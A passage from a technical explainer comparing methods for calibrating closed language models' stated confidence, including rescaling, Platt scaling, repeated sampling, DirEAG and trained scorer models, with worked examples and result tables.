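| Llama-2-70B | 0.22 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.07 |

The researchers' definition of ECE mentions squaring the gaps, so these figures may not be comparable with those of other studies.

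Asking for four guesses helped every model, but rescaling the confidence of a single guess helped more for all except GPT-3.5. The four-guess prompt therefore seems to work mainly by lowering the stated confidence. It did not reliably improve discrimination, since accuracy on the questions a model was most confident about fell in nine of 15 comparisons and rose in five.

Later results are less encouraging. Kapoor and colleagues tried several of these prompts on open models and found that none was consistently better than the others. They report that *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reached the same conclusion, and also found that even GPT-4's stated confidence was of limited use for telling right answers from wrong ones.

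Asking for a list of guesses can also make answers less accurate, so it is a poor format for questions that need step-by-step reasoning. In *DirEAG*, Xu, Zhu and Gao (2026) asked three small open models for five guesses on math problems. ECE was worse than with a plain prompt in five of nine combinations of model and test. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 53% to 7%, partly because it sometimes listed its guesses first and then worked out a different, correct answer.

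For current models, the choice of model and settings may affect calibration more than the wording of the prompt does. ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that calibration generally improved with model size and reasoning effort, though newer models were not always better calibrated. Customers can often change both the model and the reasoning effort through an ordinary API.

Simply asking a model for a probability can also be informative on very hard problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra select 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling. It stated a chance for each and then attempted the 87 that remained after an audit. The stated chances had an AUROC of 0.714. That figure is imprecise with only 87 problems, but ranking them was also harder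 because the selection excluded any problem the model gave less than a 50% chance.

### Rescaling the stated numbers

Suppose a customer grades 300 answers from a closed model that used only three confidence levels:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 200 | 130 | 65% |
| 70% | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| 50% | 40 | 14 | 35% |

From then on, a program replaces every 90% with 65%, every 70% with 50% and every 50% with 35%. On the graded answers, this reduces the ECE from 0.23 to 0 and the Brier score from 0.28 to 0.23. The match will be less exact on new answers, because the measured accuracies have standard errors of about 3 points for the 200 answers at 90% and 8 points for the 40 at 50%. A few hundred graded answers are therefore enough for this method if the model states only a few different confidence levels, as many models do.

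The AUROC is 0.60 before and after recalibration. The 200 answers originally given at 90% confidence include 130 right ones and 70 wrong ones, and all of them now have a confidence of 65%. A rule based only on the stated number must give the same result for all 200, so no amount of graded data can help it separate the right answers from the wrong ones. If the customer has time to check 100 of the 200, they can only choose at random and will find about 35 of the 70 mistakes.

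When a model uses many different numbers, some will have too few graded answers to measure separately. The customer can then fit a smooth curve:

$$q' = \sigma\bigl(a + b\,\operatorname{logit}(q)\bigr), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(q) = \ln\frac{q}{1-q},$$

where *q* is the stated confidence, *q*′ is the corrected one, and σ is the inverse of the logit. This is called Platt scaling. In the example, *a* = −0.62 and *b* = 0.56 turn 90% into 65%, 70% into 46% and 50% into 35%. The simpler version, temperature scaling, fixes *a* at zero. It always leaves 50% unchanged, so it can't correct a model that is right only 35% of the time when it states 50%. In both versions a stated 100% has an infinite logit, so the program first lowers it slightly.

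As long as *b* is positive, the curve keeps the answers in the same order, so the AUROC stays the same. In *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024) applied a similar curve to the token probabilities of GPT-3.5's answers. On CoQA, a set of questions about passages of text, the ECE fell from 0.11 to 0.03 and the AUROC stayed at 0.70.

Rescaling also works when a model states its confidence in words. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 choose phrases such as "likely" or "almost certain" and first converted them to numbers using a survey of how people understand them. They then replaced the survey's numbers with GPT-4's measured accuracy for each phrase on separate questions. This reduced the ECE from 0.24 to 0.08 on TruthfulQA and from 0.15 to 0.03 on SciQ. On TriviaQA, where GPT-4 was already well calibrated, the change made almost no difference.

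In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, GPT-5.6 Sol gave almost all its answers nearly the same confidence. Rescaling could lower its average confidence to match its accuracy, but the confidences would still be nearly the same across answers. Claude Fable 5 used a wider range of confidences, so its rescaled confidences could vary more between answers.

The correction also applies only to questions like the graded ones. If the model is right 40% of the time when it states 90% on harder questions, correcting that to 65% still leaves it overconfident by 25 percentage points. Kapoor and colleagues fitted temperature scaling on other datasets, which may be why they found that stated confidence generally remained poorly calibrated on MMLU.

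### Asking the same question several times

Asking a model the same question several times can help distinguish between answers that have the same stated confidence. If the answers to two questions both have a stated confidence of 90%, but one appears in all five replies and the other in only two of five, the second is more likely to be wrong.

How well agreement works depends on the questions. Tian and colleagues used agreement among ten replies as the confidence. For GPT-4, the average ECE was 0.25, worse than the 0.19 for a single stated confidence. On TruthfulQA, the ECE for agreement was 0.45, probably because a model that has learned a common misconception repeats it across replies.

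Agreement works much better on math, where wrong answers tend to differ from each other. The table gives averages of the results Xu, Zhu and Gao report for their three models on three sets of math problems.

| Method | Replies per question | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence | 1 | 60% | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Five guesses in one reply | 1 | 50% | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Agreement among five replies | 5 | 67% | 0.13 | 0.78 |
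| Average of five stated confidences | 5 | 67% | 0.11 | 0.82 |
| SteerConf | 5 | 60% | 0.09 | 0.85 |
| Counted answers, rescaled | 5 | 67% | 0.04 | 0.82 |
| DirEAG | 5 | 67% | 0.04 | 0.83 |

The last four methods use five different prompts, which ask the model to be anything from very cautious to very confident. This design comes from SteerConf, an earlier method that combines the replies by a fixed rule. DirEAG learns how to combine them from graded answers:

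1. Ask the question once with each of the five prompts.
2. Rescale each stated confidence with the curve above, using a different *a* for each prompt, because "90%" after a cautious prompt may mean more than "90%" after a confident one.
3. For each distinct answer, add up its rescaled confidences, giving more weight to the more reliable prompts.
4. Add part of the remaining doubt (1 minus each confidence) to an extra option, "none of these answers".
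5. Divide each total by the sum of all the totals, choose the answer with the largest share, and rescale that share to match measured accuracy.

Suppose three replies say Canberra, with rescaled confidences of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and two say Sydney, with 0.6 and 0.5. The totals are 2.1 for Canberra and 1.1 for Sydney. The remaining doubt across the five replies adds up to 1.8, and if half of it counts, "none of these" gets 0.9. If the prompts have equal weights and we ignore the small starting amount that DirEAG gives every option, Canberra's share is 2.1/4.1, or 51%. The last step might turn this into 70% if answers with a 51% share are right 70% of the time.

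Most of the gain comes from counting answers and rescaling the result. A version of DirEAG that ignores the stated confidences had practically the same average ECE and an AUROC only 0.01 lower. Without the final rescaling, DirEAG's average ECE was 0.24. The stated confidences helped most for Gemma-2-9B on the hardest problems, where they raised the AUROC from 0.78 to 0.83. A customer could reasonably start with the simpler version that ignores stated confidences.

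These results may not carry over to other uses. Xu, Zhu and Gao fitted the method's parameters separately for each model and problem set, so the results don't show how well it works on a new kind of question. They also tested only questions with numerical answers, which a program can easily compare, and only open models with at most 9 billion parameters.

Agreement is less useful for open-ended answers. On MMLU questions without answer choices, Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement could be well calibrated but was very weak at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. Agreement also depends on the sampling settings. If the model always outputs the most probable token, all ten replies are identical and every answer gets 100% confidence.

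### Training a second model to score the answers

A customer can grade a closed model's answers and train an open model to predict, from the question and the answer, whether the answer is right. Kapoor and colleagues classify calibration methods that need training as white-box and contrast them with black-box methods that work on closed models. This method needs training but still works on a closed model, because the customer trains a separate model and needs only that model's weights.

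Ulmer and colleagues' method, APRICOT, uses a small text model, DeBERTaV3, as the scorer. They collected GPT-3.5's answers to 12,000 questions, grouped similar questions automatically, and labeled each answer with the accuracy in its group, as Lin and colleagues did for arithmetic. They also trained a version directly on whether each answer was right.

| Confidence in GPT-3.5's answers | TriviaQA: ECE | TriviaQA: AUROC | CoQA: ECE | CoQA: AUROC |
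|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's stated percentage | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.54 |
| Second model, right or wrong labels | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.13 | 0.81 |
| Second model, group-accuracy labels | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

With group-accuracy labels, the second model discriminated better than GPT-3.5's own confidence on both sets. GPT-3.5 was better calibrated on TriviaQA.

The weak calibration with right or wrong labels probably comes from how the training examples were weighted. Ulmer and colleagues made right and wrong answers count equally overall, although GPT-3.5 was right 85% of the time on TriviaQA. This weighting pushes the predicted probabilities away from the true ones, so the comparison doesn't show that group-accuracy labels are better in general.

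The scorer also did fairly well when given only the question, so it had partly learned which questions GPT-3.5 tends to get wrong. Adding the answer to its input improved the results, and adding GPT-3.5's written reasoning improved them further.

A larger scorer can draw on more knowledge of its own. *ConfTuner* trained Llama-3.1-8B with the tokenized Brier score and used it to score GPT-4o's answers. The table compares its scores with GPT-4o's own confidence and with Ensemble, which queries GPT-4o three times.

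| Confidence in GPT-4o's answers | Average ECE | Average AUROC | AUROC, StrategyQA | AUROC, average of other four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, asked once | 0.164 | 0.595 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o, asked three times | 0.150 | 0.641 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| Trained Llama-3.1-8B | 0.097 | 0.628 | 0.65 | 0.62 |

The trained scorer clearly improved calibration. Nearly all of the improvement came from HotpotQA and TruthfulQA, where GPT-4o's own confidence was worst calibrated (ECE of 0.26 and 0.31, respectively). Rescaling GPT-4o's stated confidence might have achieved much of the same improvement, but the paper doesn't test this.

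The gain in discrimination is less convincing. About three quarters of it came from StrategyQA, and on the other four datasets the AUROC rose by only 0.01 on average. Asking GPT-4o three times gave better discrimination overall, but it requires three GPT-4o replies instead of one reply and a pass through a much smaller model.

Kapoor and colleagues provide better evidence that a scorer can judge the answer, not just the difficulty of the question. They trained scorers on 1,000 graded answers and got better results than with prompting or sampling. In another experiment, they replaced every answer in the training data with an incorrect one but kept the original right-or-wrong labels, so only the question could help predict the label. The resulting scorer was surprisingly good but much worse than one trained on the real answers.

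Since their Mistral-7B scorer also worked on LLaMA-2-7B's answers, they conclude that one strong model could score many others, including closed ones.

A scorer's ranking may carry over to new tasks better than its calibration. Kapoor and colleagues tested their trained scorers on 62 programming problems, a task missing from the training data. Compared with an untrained scorer, AUROC rose for all three models, but ECE got worse for two of them. One of those models had solved only two of the problems, so its AUROC means little.

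A second model has no access to the closed model's activations or, unless the provider returns them, its token probabilities, so it can't use any internal sign that an answer is a guess. A single reply also doesn't show whether the closed model would give the same answer again. The loss may be small, since models had little or no advantage in predicting their own correctness in the earlier comparisons.

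The bigger problem may be that the second model lacks the facts needed to check the closed model's answers. For example, a scorer with 8 billion parameters may not have learned where an obscure actor was born. If a large closed model names a birthplace, the scorer can then only estimate how often the closed model gets such questions right. As closed models improve, a small scorer will probably miss a larger share of their remaining mistakes.

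The score also doesn't change the closed model's wording. A reply such as "It's definitely Sydney" will still sound certain next to a score of 30%, so an application should either prompt the closed model not to express confidence or remove words like "definitely" before showing the reply.

### When each method is enough

| Method | Calibration | Discrimination | Cost per answer | Graded answers needed |
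|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses | Often better on factual questions, can be worse on math | Little consistent change | One longer reply | None |
| Rescaling | Good on similar questions | No change | Almost nothing | A few hundred |
| Repeated replies | Better, and good on math after rescaling | Large gain on math, weak on open-ended answers | Three to ten replies | None, or a graded set for rescaling |
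| Second model | Usually much better | Varies from almost no gain to a large one | One pass through a smaller model | 1,000 to 12,000 |

Rescaling is enough to estimate how many answers in a batch are wrong, as long as the questions stay similar. It is also enough for deciding which answers to check if the stated confidence already ranks them well. If most answers have the same confidence, the customer needs to sample several replies to each question or use a second model.

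Repeated replies suit a small number of important questions with short answers. A second model suits a service that answers many questions of the same kind and already has graded answers, for example from customer complaints or expert reviews, as long as these include ordinary right answers too. Changing the prompt is the only method here that can be applied without graded answers or extra replies, but the customer still needs some graded answers to check whether it worked.

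It is uncertain how close these methods come to training the model itself. In *ConfTuner*'s tests on open models, asking three times and averaging the confidences improved calibration much less than training did. But *ConfTuner* didn't rescale the averages, and rescaling would probably have removed much of the difference on questions similar to the graded ones. A fair test would compare a trained model with the same model without the training, using averaged and rescaled confidences for the latter, both on questions similar to the graded ones and on new kinds.
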